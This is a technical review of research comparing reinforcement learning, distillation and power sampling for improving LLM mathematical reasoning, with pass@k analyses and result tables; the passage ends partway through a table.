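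Training on a thousand R1 traces raised accuracy on the medium questions from 14% to 93%. The subject of the traces hardly mattered, since models trained only on algebra, only on geometry or only on logic puzzles all reached about 90%. Results were worse with the thousand shortest R1 traces, and with traces from Google's Gemini model on a comparable set of questions, so the length and style of the traces did matter. To solve the medium questions, the student model seems to have needed to learn R1's way of reasoning at length and checking its own work.

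The starting model could very likely have solved most of the medium questions with more attempts. The first thousand traces mainly made it reliable on those questions, which is sharpening in the terms used for RL. The model had failed half of them in all eight attempts, but a success rate as high as 31% is consistent with eight failures. Yue and colleagues found that a much smaller Qwen base model solved 23 of the same 30 AIME problems when allowed up to 1,024 attempts. Even if that model solved all 14 easy and medium questions, it must also have solved nine of the harder ones.

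The table suggests the same for larger amounts of data. Between 2,000 and 20,000 traces, accuracy on the hard questions rose from 39% to about 50%, while the share of all questions solved at least once stayed around 80%. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the students trained on a thousand traces can solve about as many questions as R1 and that their main weakness is instability. (The comparison flatters the students somewhat, because they had 32 attempts and R1 had eight.)

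They trace this instability to errors that accumulate over several steps. They split one hard question, which asks for a length in a triangle inscribed in a circle, into four parts. A model trained on a thousand traces got the parts right 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 33% on the whole question, and the model solved it in three attempts out of eight. QwQ-32B, which had extensive RL training, got the last part right 87.5% of the time and solved the whole question in six attempts out of eight. On this question, the weaker model failed because of mistakes in the final step rather than because it lacked an idea.

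Other researchers go further and question whether students learn any reasoning from such small data sets. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that even ten examples with corrupted content can improve reasoning substantially, which would mean that the student mostly copies a format. It also covers contrary evidence, including models that learned simple skills from worked examples and then combined them to solve new kinds of problems. Both can be true if students first learn the format from a few examples and need much more data to learn the skills.

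### Where students stop learning

Accuracy on the hard questions grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of traces and levels off at about 65% with a million. R1 itself scores 78% on these questions, and QwQ-32B scores 71%. Sun and colleagues can't say how much of QwQ's advantage comes from RL, because its developers haven't disclosed its training data.

On the four extremely hard questions, nearly every student scored zero. A few of the models trained on a thousand traces succeeded about once in 128 attempts. The researchers put questions in this tier because existing models did badly on them, so low scores are partly a result of that selection. But the students' teacher, R1, also gave them little to learn from, since it solved these questions in only 3 of 32 attempts.

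In one problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The straightforward method is to go through the cases by the number of blue corners. R1 instead keeps trying to apply inclusion–exclusion, a general counting formula, to all the possible rotations, which makes the problem much more complicated. It can count the case with four blue corners when given only that case, but on the full problem it often ends a long calculation with a hasty, wrong answer.

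A student that learns from R1's traces will mostly get examples of the general formula. If the researchers keep only correct solutions, the traces will include few problems of this sort. More data from the same teacher can't help much. Sun and colleagues treat R1's ability as an upper limit for models trained on its traces. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the SFT objective doesn't guarantee it. A student might combine things that the teacher never combined, or it might have learned something in pretraining that the teacher never learned.

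The students' solutions still resemble their teacher's, though. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the students' solutions to the medium questions with R1's. It rated about half of them almost identical in strategy and the rest mostly similar, whichever branch of mathematics the student had trained on. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT makes models rely on familiar strategies. The evidence would be stronger if they had also compared the starting model's solutions with R1's, since some medium questions may have only one natural way to solve them.

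### What a student can lose

SFT can also make a model worse. After training on only 100 traces, the model in the table above solved fewer questions than it had before, and its accuracy on the easy ones fell from 72% to 41%. Perhaps it had lost its old way of answering before it had properly learned the new one. With 200 traces, its accuracy on the easy questions rose to 78%.

Students that improve overall can also fail questions that the base model solved. In the DeepMath experiment, the SFT model failed 25 Olympiad questions and 18 Minerva questions that the base model had solved. Some of these losses will be due to luck, in either the base model's success or the student's failure, but Wu and colleagues also cite work by Yuetai Li and colleagues on "temporal forgetting", in which models trained with either SFT or RL failed questions they had solved earlier.

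Kim and colleagues looked at 18 MATH500 questions that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only model completely failed seven of them, DeepSeek's distilled model two, and an RL-trained model three.

Some of these losses would be expected even if training changed nothing. A question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of producing no success in the next 256 attempts, and one with a rate of 4 in 256 has a 2% chance. If the 18 questions were spread evenly over that range, a second round of sampling from the same model would lose two or three, about as many as the distilled and RL-trained models lost. The reasoning-only model's seven losses are harder to explain this way, unless nearly all 18 questions had been solved just once. On these few questions, the reasoning-only model lost more than the RL-trained one, but DeepSeek's distilled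 model, which also learned by SFT from a teacher, did not.

According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, SFT can also impair subsequent RL in models that work with images. A developer who plans to add RL after distillation would therefore want to check more than the student's accuracy.

### Apples and oranges

Kim and colleagues say that comparing RL with distillation is comparing apples and oranges, because RL works with what the model already has while distillation supplies something from outside. This is a serious objection to the usual way of presenting the contrast. In the DeepMath experiment, both runs used the same problems, but the RL run got only the final answers, while the SFT run got complete solutions.

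A teacher's trace can provide far more information than rewards do. A reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit per rollout, so 16 rollouts on a question provide at most 16 bits, and almost none if the model is nearly certain to fail every time. A 5,000-token trace with a perplexity of 1.4 under the student contains about 2,400 bits that the student could not have predicted (5,000 × log₂ 1.4). Most of these bits presumably concern wording, but if even one in a hundred concerns the mathematics, the trace provides more information about how to solve the problem than all 16 rewards.

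The results in this section also count against the loss function as an explanation for the contrast. Kim and colleagues' student and DeepSeek's distilled model both learned by SFT, and so with the same forward KL objective, but only one of them became able to solve new problems. The difference must come from the teacher, the problems or the amount of data.

These experiments don't show whether RL is a worse learning method than SFT, because the two methods had different information to learn from. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants a small model to solve more problems and has access to a stronger one. For that developer, distillation is more likely to work than RL, provided that there is enough data and the teacher can solve the problems in question. The developer of the strongest model doesn't have this option, because it has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

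The teachers, R1 and QwQ-32B, both went through extensive RL themselves. Some of what their students gain may come from that RL, and some from the larger model's pretraining. Comparing a student taught by R1 with one taught by R1's base model would help separate the two sources, as long as both students learned from the same number of correct solutions to the same problems.

In distillation on the student's own samples, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so the information and the text come from different models. The experiments by Yue, Wu, Kim and Sun and their colleagues do not include such a run. If it raised pass@256 where RL on the same problems did not, the teacher's information would be the likely cause, since the student would have written all the training text. If pass@256 did not rise, the result would be harder to interpret, because the teacher might have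 had nothing to add, or the student's samples might never have come near a solution.

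## Why RL training loses problems the model could solve

At the exact optimum of the RL objective, no problem should become harder to solve, but in real training runs, models do lose the ability to solve some problems. To find out why, researchers have tracked individual problems through training and measured how learning one affects the others.

### Which problems improve and which get worse

Kim and colleagues grouped the MATH500 questions by how often their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved each one in 256 attempts, then regrouped them after RL. Of the 78 questions the model had solved 65 to 128 times before RL, 65 (83.3%) moved up to the top group (more than 128 times), 12 stayed in the same group and one moved down. Of the 18 questions it had solved only one to four times, 11 (61.1%) stayed in the same group, four moved up and three (16.7%) went unsolved in every attempt after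 RL.

The same contrast appears in the training questions. The average success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on questions the model had solved 65 to 128 times, by 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times, and by 0.5 points on those it had never solved.

Kim and colleagues conclude that RL improves the easier questions at the expense of the hardest. The improvement on easier questions is clear, but the evidence of harm to the hardest is weak. Chance alone could explain the three questions that fell to zero successes. The number of test questions with no successes rose only from 14 to 15, so the trained model must have solved at least two questions that the base model never did. The base model was also given the bare question, while the trained model was given Qwen's chat format.

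Even the gain of 0.5 points matters more than it seems, because a model with a 0.5% success rate on a question has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. However, the average gain may come from a handful of questions, and some of it would appear without any training, because Kim and colleagues selected questions with no successes in the first round.

### How learning one problem can damage another

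Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by which questions supply the gradient. A question with a success rate of 0.4 produces a mixture of right and wrong answers in about 98% of groups of eight rollouts. At a success rate of 0.01, only 8% of groups are mixed, and nearly all the others have zero advantage. The easier questions therefore determine most updates, but those updates also change the weights that produce answers to the hard questions. If an update makes a correct solution to a hard question less likely, there is usually no reward signal to reverse the change.

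Kim and colleagues did not measure this effect directly. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, came closer. Suppose an update uses one response, y, to a problem x. The learning rate is η and the response's advantage is A. For a small update, the log-probability of a response y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

η × A × [gradient of log π(y | x) · gradient of log π(y′ | x′)]

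The dot product in brackets is positive if raising the probability of one response also tends to raise that of the other, and negative if it tends to lower the other's. A correct solution to the second problem can therefore lose probability when training rewards a response that conflicts with it or penalises a wrong response that resembles it. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

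Calculating these dot products for a whole language model takes a lot of computation, so they measured changes in probability instead. They sampled four responses from the base model to each training problem and tracked the probabilities of those responses during RL. The updates increasingly affected responses outside the current batch, and the correct ones became steadily less likely. Clipping, the usual limit on how far one step can move the model, did not prevent this because it only acts on responses in the batch.

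This is good evidence that real training departs from the exact optimum, where correct responses only gain probability. It doesn't show that the model became worse at those problems, because it could have been solving them in other ways.

RL training can make a correct method less likely even on a problem that the method solves. Suppose a model uses a common correct method with probability 0.6, gives a wrong answer with probability 0.39, and uses a rare correct method with probability 0.01. In a simple softmax model with one adjustable score for each option, the average policy-gradient update makes the common method more likely and the other two options less likely. The rare method becomes slightly more likely when the model samples it, but this gain is smaller than the loss from raising the common method's score. The model still becomes more successful on this problem, but the update hurts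 it on some other problem where only the rare method works.

Nguyen and colleagues found something like this in Qwen's mathematics models, which sometimes write a program to solve a problem and sometimes reason in words. Reasoning in words was more accurate on the training problems at first, while code was more accurate on Minerva. During RL, the models gradually stopped using code. On Minerva, pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1% for the 1.5B model and from 66.9% to 60.7% for the 7B model, although first-attempt accuracy rose for both.

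They also found that, across pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference went with larger falls in pass@128. This correlation may not mean that interference causes the falls. Interference and pass@128 both get worse as training continues, so checkpoints further apart would tend to show larger changes in both even if neither caused the other.

### Losses build up during training

In the runs by Nguyen and colleagues, average pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Yue and colleagues also found that pass@256 declined as training continued, while first-attempt accuracy on their training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

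Wu and colleagues provide a more detailed record. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps. On the 675 olympiad questions, the results at 256 attempts were:

| Training step | pass@256 (%) | Questions gained since the start | Questions lost since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | – | – |
| 30 | 86.7 | 13 | 22 |
| 60 | 86.8 | 16 | 24 |
| 120 | 86.5 | 13 | 23 |
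| 180 | 84.0 | 6 | 33 |
| 240 | 82.8 | 6 | 41 |
| 300 | 79.7 | 5 | 61 |

For the first 120 steps, the number of problems lost barely changed, and many of the losses and gains could be sampling luck. After that, the number lost rose steadily and the number gained fell. Luck would not produce such a trend, so the later training probably reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

Wu and colleagues also report temporary expansion on AIME 2025 and Minerva, but the largest net gain was one question on each test, from 21 to 22 of 30 on AIME 2025 and from 170 to 171 of 272 on Minerva. Neither gain is large enough to distinguish from chance. By step 300 the totals had fallen to 20 and 159, a substantial loss on Minerva.

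Some falls in pass@k may have little to do with reasoning. The largest fall Nguyen and colleagues report, from 48.2% to 25.3%, was for a small Llama model on AIME 2025. Only about 0.3% of its single attempts there were correct, so many of its successes over repeated attempts were probably lucky guesses, which became rarer as RL made its answers less varied.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tests whether the later part of training is worthwhile by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the MATH training set. Over the last three quarters of this run, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on the held-out MATH500 problems stayed at about 72%. Averaged over Minerva and the olympiad questions, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2%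 to 70.6%.

### Does one success mean a problem is finished?

The same study explains the losses as overtraining, which it defines as further training on a problem that has almost nothing left to add to the chosen measure. For pass@k, the value of a small improvement in the success rate p comes from differentiating the usual formula:

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

At k = 1 this equals 1 for every p, so an improvement on an easy problem counts as much as one on a hard problem. At k = 256 it depends heavily on p:

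| Success rate p | Chance of at least one success in 8 rollouts | pass@256 | Marginal value at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.23 | 198 |
| 0.005 | 3.9% | 0.72 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.92 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.999998 | 0.0005 |
| 0.125 | 66% | practically 1 | practically 0 |

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the observed success rate is 0.125, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 1. The researchers conclude that any problem with at least one success has practically no room to improve on pass@256, and that most updates in ordinary RLVR can therefore no longer extend what the model can solve.

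The formula is right, but one success in eight doesn't show that p is close to 0.125. The success may come from a problem with p = 0.005, where pass@256 is only about 0.72 and improvement is still valuable. How often this happens depends on the training set. If it contains ten problems with p = 0.005 for every one with p = 0.125, about half of the groups with exactly one success come from the harder problems. The claim is more reasonable for the MATH training set, because the model already solves most of those problems fairly often.

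A second objection is that the marginal value measures only a problem's contribution to its own pass@k and ignores skills that carry over to harder problems. The study's evidence of expansion on held-out questions must reflect such transfer, since the model never trained on them. Updates on easier problems may therefore have caused some of the gains as well as the losses.

### Training less on solved problems

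To test their explanation, the researchers trained several models, each updated only on problems with a particular number of successes among the eight rollouts. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Runs that used problems with more successes tended to do worse.

Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from groups with no successes. This run instead gave every wrong response a reward of −1, so training made the sampled wrong answers less likely without rewarding a correct one. That can make a correct solution more likely, but it can also make the model's guesses more varied. Some of the selected problems were already within the model's reach. Even a problem with a pass@256 of 0.99 produces no success in 87% of groups of eight. The result supports the idea that the choice of problems affects pass@256, but it doesn't show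 that the model learned new methods on the hardest ones.

The study then proposes a less drastic method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It first assumes that all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, updates that assumption using the number of successes among the rollouts, and averages the marginal value over the resulting distribution. At k = 256, a problem with no successes gets a value of 8.73 and one with a single success gets 0.27, so the second problem still has some value for training. The main runs used k = 16, which spreads the weight more widely. These runs gave most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one, two or three, and none to the rest.

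The comparison below includes W-RF, the method on which BBG builds. W-RF reduces the weight of rewards for correct responses. All scores are percentages:

| Training | Olympiad, pass@1 | Olympiad, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
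| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

BBG kept most of the gain in accuracy and avoided the net loss of coverage. Stopping W-RF early had much of the same effect, which suggests that a large part of the loss comes from training for too long. Neither method clearly expanded coverage on these two tests. BBG raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but this is a difference of only three questions, and each method had only one training run. Nguyen and colleagues also improved pass@k by skipping problems that the model's most likely response already solved, but they changed the KL penalty at the same time.

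The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 80.9% of Minerva within 256 attempts in the BBG comparison, but 66.9% in tests by Nguyen and colleagues and 63.2% in tests by Wu and colleagues. The BBG score may be higher partly because that comparison accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was correct. These differences between studies are larger than the effect of RL within any of them, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models tested under the same conditions.

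*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* protects the hardest problems from training instead of concentrating on them. It uses the term "pass@k inversion" for a rise in pass@1 accompanied by a fall in pass@k, and attributes this mainly to boundary problems, which have a success rate below 10% but a pass@256 above 0.4 (equivalent to a success rate above about 0.2%). Its method samples eight responses from the original model to each training problem. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, training ignores the reward and only penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on that problem.

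The paper reports averages over three training runs with different random seeds. On Omni-MATH, protection raised pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0% and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. In a separate analysis of 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems, while the protected runs lost 91.

These results deserve little weight until someone reproduces them, because the paper contains two unexplained discrepancies. First, it reports that GRPO lost an average of 201 problems of all kinds, which can't be right if GRPO lost 654 boundary problems in the same set. Second, its eight scores for the base model and its first GRPO run, which cover pass@1 and pass@256 on two benchmarks, all match Yue and colleagues' previously published scores to one decimal place, even though the paper describes 1,000 training updates and Yue and colleagues' run took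 150 steps. The paper's own GRPO runs differ from one another by up to 2.3 points, so such a close match between separate experiments would be very surprising.

One of its single-run comparisons leaves the protected problems out of training altogether. Repeating this comparison over several seeds would show whether the penalty itself preserves rare solutions, or whether it is enough not to train on problems the model rarely solves.

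### Gains hidden by a net loss

The overtraining study also counted the problems that the model started and stopped solving during ordinary RLVR. On 976 held-out questions from AIME 2025, Minerva and the olympiad set, the base model solved 711 within 256 attempts and failed 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711, a net loss of 114 questions, or 11.7% of the total.

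Some of these changes are luck. If the success rate on a question stayed the same, each success would be equally likely to fall in either round of sampling. A single success would fall in a given round half the time, but five successes would all fall in that round only about 3% of the time. The losses are much stronger evidence of real change than the gains, because the model lost 32 questions that the base model had solved at least five times, but solved only three of the newly gained questions that often.

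We can also use the lost questions to estimate roughly how many gains luck could produce. The base model had solved 61 of them exactly once. If its true success rate on those was about 1 in 256, the unchanged model would fail around 22 of them in another 256 attempts. Luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could account for more than half of the 38 gains at epoch 20. But some gains are probably real. On one question, the model went from no successes to at least ten, which would very rarely happen by chance.

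The pass@256 curve would look the same if RL had gained no questions and lost 114. Yue and colleagues' finding that pass@k falls during training therefore doesn't rule out real expansion on some problems, but it isn't evidence of expansion either. The problem-by-problem counts support far fewer real gains than the initial figure of 70 suggests.

More sampling could separate the questions on which the success rate rose substantially from those the base model missed by chance. Giving both models 8,192 attempts at each of the 38 questions would take about 311,000 responses per model, compared with about 250,000 to test one model on all 976 questions at 256 attempts each.

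## Attempts to reproduce the gains of RL from the base model alone

If RL only sharpens a model, other ways of sharpening it should give similar gains, even without a reward. Researchers have tested this by sampling from base models differently and by fine-tuning them on their own answers. Others have kept RL but replaced the reward with one that carries little or no information about correctness.

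If a method using only the base model matched RL's scores, it would show that the model can reach those scores without any information about which answers are right. It wouldn't prove that RL works the same way, because two methods can reach the same score by solving different problems.

### Sharpening whole responses

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen a base model by sampling from its power distribution. If the base model gives a response y the probability p(y), the power distribution gives it a probability proportional to

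p(y)^α, with α greater than 1

At α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

This resembles lowering the temperature. Sampling at temperature 0.25 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time and rescales them at every step, so it chooses each token without accounting for what is likely to follow. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. A model working out 2 + 2 first chooses to plan (probability 0.4) or guess (0.6), then gives an answer. It answers 4 with probability 0.95 if it plans and 0.55 if it guesses, and otherwise answers 5.

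| Response | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, then 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, then 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, then 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

At the low temperature, the model guesses 84% of the time because a guess is the more likely first step. Under the power distribution, it plans 55% of the time because the most likely complete response begins with a plan. Accuracy rises from 71% to 74% with the low temperature and to 86% with the power distribution.

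The power distribution helps in this example because the most likely response is correct. If "guess, then 5" had been the most likely response, the power distribution would have made the model wrong more often.

The power distribution also differs from the optimum of RLVR with a KL penalty, which preserves the base model's relative probabilities among correct responses. If one correct solution is nine times as likely as another under the base model, the power distribution at α = 4 makes it 6,561 times as likely.

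### Sampling from the power distribution

Turning p(y)^α into a probability means dividing by its sum over every possible response, which no one can compute. Karan and Du therefore use Metropolis–Hastings, a standard algorithm that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. They build up a response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The base model writes the next block at temperature 0.25.
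2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. The base model rewrites everything from that position to the end of the current block.
4. The sampler accepts or rejects the new version, using the rule below.
5. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block.

If x is the current text and x′ the new version, the sampler accepts x′ with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α / p(x)^α] × [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)])

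Here q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. The second ratio corrects for the rewriting step producing some texts more readily than others. If that ratio is 1 and the new version is half as likely as the old one, the sampler accepts it one time in 16. With enough attempts, the accepted texts would follow the power distribution exactly, and the procedure never checks whether an answer is correct.

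Karan and Du compared this sampler with GRPO, which they ran on the MATH training set. MATH500 therefore tests the kind of problem that GRPO trained on, while HumanEval (the 164 programming problems once used for Codex) and GPQA (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions) do not. Scores are percentages for a single answer:

| Starting model | Test | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
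|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
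| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling gives about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Lowering the temperature alone, which requires no training or extra computation, gives 67% of that gain for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one.

The programming results make power sampling look better than it is relative to RL, because GRPO had trained only on mathematics. Its HumanEval scores show how well that training carries over to code, and RL on programming problems might have done much better. The largest gap, nearly 60 points on Phi-3.5, comes from a GRPO run that barely improved the model at mathematics and made it worse at programming, so it is weak evidence about how power sampling compares with successful RL.

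In the table, the two Qwen base models have the same scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, to a tenth of a point, although their training differed. Such a match is unlikely, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

Power sampling did not reduce pass@k the way RL often does. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored above GRPO at every k greater than 1 and matched the base model at the largest k shown. Ji and colleagues found similar results with up to 16 attempts. This suggests a model can become more accurate without losing coverage. However, 16 attempts is far fewer than the hundreds at which base models usually overtake RL-trained ones.

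The sampler is slow. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling at their average response length of 679 tokens. Their approximation drops a term that is negligible only for long responses, and including it raises the factor to about 11. They compare the total to one pass of GRPO training over a data set of the same size, but a developer only has to train with GRPO once, while the sampler generates the extra tokens for every question.

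### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting. They prove that the power distribution chooses each token with a probability proportional to

p(token)^α × ζ(token)

where ζ(token) is the sum of p(continuation)^α over everything that could follow. The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling and the second is the missing information about the future. In the example above, ζ is 0.81 for planning and 0.13 for guessing. Multiplying by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴ gives 0.021 and 0.017, so planning wins.

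In practice, they estimate ζ for the eight most likely candidates by sampling eight continuations of each. On MATH500, this cut the average time per question from 2.5 to 0.22 minutes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised accuracy slightly, to 75.8%. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, keep Metropolis–Hastings but rewrite mainly from points where the model is uncertain about its next token. They also reach 75.8% and report speedups of up to 12.6 times. The speedup involves a further approximation, because their acceptance rule leaves out a correction for choosing some positions more often than others.

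Ji and colleagues' sampler matches RL less closely on DeepSeek-Math-7B. It scores 46.4% on MATH500 and 48.7% on HumanEval, while DeepSeek's RL-trained model scores 49.2% and 52.4%. DeepSeek had also instruction-tuned that model before RL. On GPQA the sampler beats the RL-trained model, but sampling at a low temperature beats both.

Their results also include majority voting, an older method that needs no reward. Taking the most common final answer among 16 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 78.9% on MATH500, slightly above GRPO's 78.5%. Voting counts together all solutions that reach the same answer, which power sampling does not do. If a correct answer has many solutions that are each unlikely, voting can find it where the power distribution would favour a single, more likely solution that is wrong.

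All these comparisons use modest GRPO runs or one early RL model, at 7 billion parameters or fewer. Ji and colleagues also improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.7% to 74.8% on MATH500, but did not compare it with an RL-trained version. None of the comparisons includes an RL run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, so they can't show that better sampling would reproduce the gains of RL at that scale.

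### Putting the sharpening into the weights

Tomihari and Sato arrive at the power distribution through RL, by setting the reward to log p(y), the log-probability of the response under the starting model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the formula for the optimum gives

p(y) × exp(log p(y) / β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

before rescaling. So α = 1 + 1/β, and α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

They also work out exactly when sharpening helps. As α increases, the rate at which accuracy changes equals the covariance between correctness and log p(y), calculated under the power distribution. When responses are simply right or wrong, that covariance is

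A(1 − A) × (average log p of correct responses − average log p of wrong ones)

where A is the current accuracy. More sharpening therefore helps if correct responses are likelier on average than wrong ones, and hurts if the reverse is true. In one check, power sampling made the output of a network with random weights more probable, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

Power sampling is slow, so Tomihari and Sato drew power samples for 500 MATH problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned model scored 64.3% on MATH500, up from 50.8% before fine-tuning. At a temperature of 0.25, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 72.2%. The model had therefore mostly learned to behave as it already did at a low temperature.

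Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, get larger gains by training the student on its own responses. A frozen copy of the original model scores 16 responses at a time, and training gives more weight to those that are more likely under the frozen copy's power distribution. At temperature 0.25, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 70.1% to 78.5%, which is about what others have published for GRPO on that model.

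They also ran GRPO themselves, from the same Qwen3-8B-Base checkpoint and with the same number of training responses. Their method scored 3.75 points higher on MATH500, 4 points higher on the school word problems of GSM8K and 5.4 points higher on AIME. Each difference is only one to two standard errors, and the runs were tiny by RL standards, with 600 groups of 16 responses. In 234 of those groups every response got the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from them. The result shows that likelihood can be a more useful signal than correctness when training is short, but it doesn't establish which would do better in a long run.

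Sharpening can also be tested on models that have already been through RL, where it should add little if RL had sharpened them as far as was useful. Ji and colleagues' sampler raised DeepSeek's RL-trained model by only one point on MATH500 (five questions), which fits that prediction. But Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gained 4.4 points by training the same model further, even though lowering its temperature had no effect. They also gained 9.25 points over their own GRPO run for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though that run had reached only 64%, well below what GRPO can achieve on this model.

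### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the samplers work for a simpler reason than their theory suggests. Two versions of a long passage can easily differ in probability by a factor of e²⁰, or about half a billion, so the sampler nearly always keeps the likelier one, whether α is 1.5 or 4. In their tests, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler acted increasingly like a search for the most probable text as α rose, and often got stuck.

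They found a similar problem with sequential Monte Carlo, a faster method that extends many partial responses in parallel, discarding some and copying others according to their weights. Of 64 responses that started with equal weight, about eight held nearly all the weight after 64 tokens. The finished responses had only six distinct beginnings.

To see whether the theory mattered, Talwar and colleagues replaced the weights with a crude rule. They wrote 16 responses at a low temperature, and after every 64 tokens kept the four most probable and duplicated them. They also trained models towards the power distribution directly, using RL with log-probability as the reward. All scores are percentages:

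| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sequential Monte Carlo | Crude selection | Trained towards the power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 28.6 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 29.7 | collapsed |
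| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 32.6 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, crude selection scores within a point of the sampler for all three models. On GPQA, it scores lower than low-temperature sampling alone, but the sampler hardly improves on low-temperature sampling there either.

The collapse of Qwen2.5-7B shows a flaw in using the power distribution as a target. Each additional token makes a response less probable. At a typical token probability of 0.9, a given 100-token response is about 38,000 times as likely as a given 200-token one. A base model still writes long responses because there are so many more of them. Raising probabilities to the fourth power increases that factor to about 2 × 10¹⁸, which can easily outweigh the greater number of long responses. Training therefore pushed the model towards very short,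 useless responses. The imperfect samplers avoid this partly because they never get close to the target distribution.

Talwar and colleagues describe their trained models as far closer to the power distribution than the samplers. Their training loss equals the KL divergence from the target minus an unknown constant, so a falling loss means the model is getting closer to the target, but the remaining distance is unknown. Some of the mixed results may reflect imperfect training. Talwar and colleagues also capped responses at 1,564 tokens, half of Karan and Du's limit.

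Their criticism is mainly of the explanation and doesn't undermine the practical finding. On mathematics problems, a base model's more probable responses are often its better ones, and selecting them recovers much of the gain from a short RL run.

### Training on the model's own correct answers

Kim and colleagues tried a different substitute, which uses the correct answers but no RL. If RL works by filtering out a model's wrong answers, fine-tuning on the ones that remain should have the same effect. For each MATH training question, they took up to eight correct answers from the 256 that their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had given, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then repeated the experiment with answers from the RL-trained version. Scores are percentages:

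| Model | Fine-tuned on correct answers from | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 64.0 | 62.6 |
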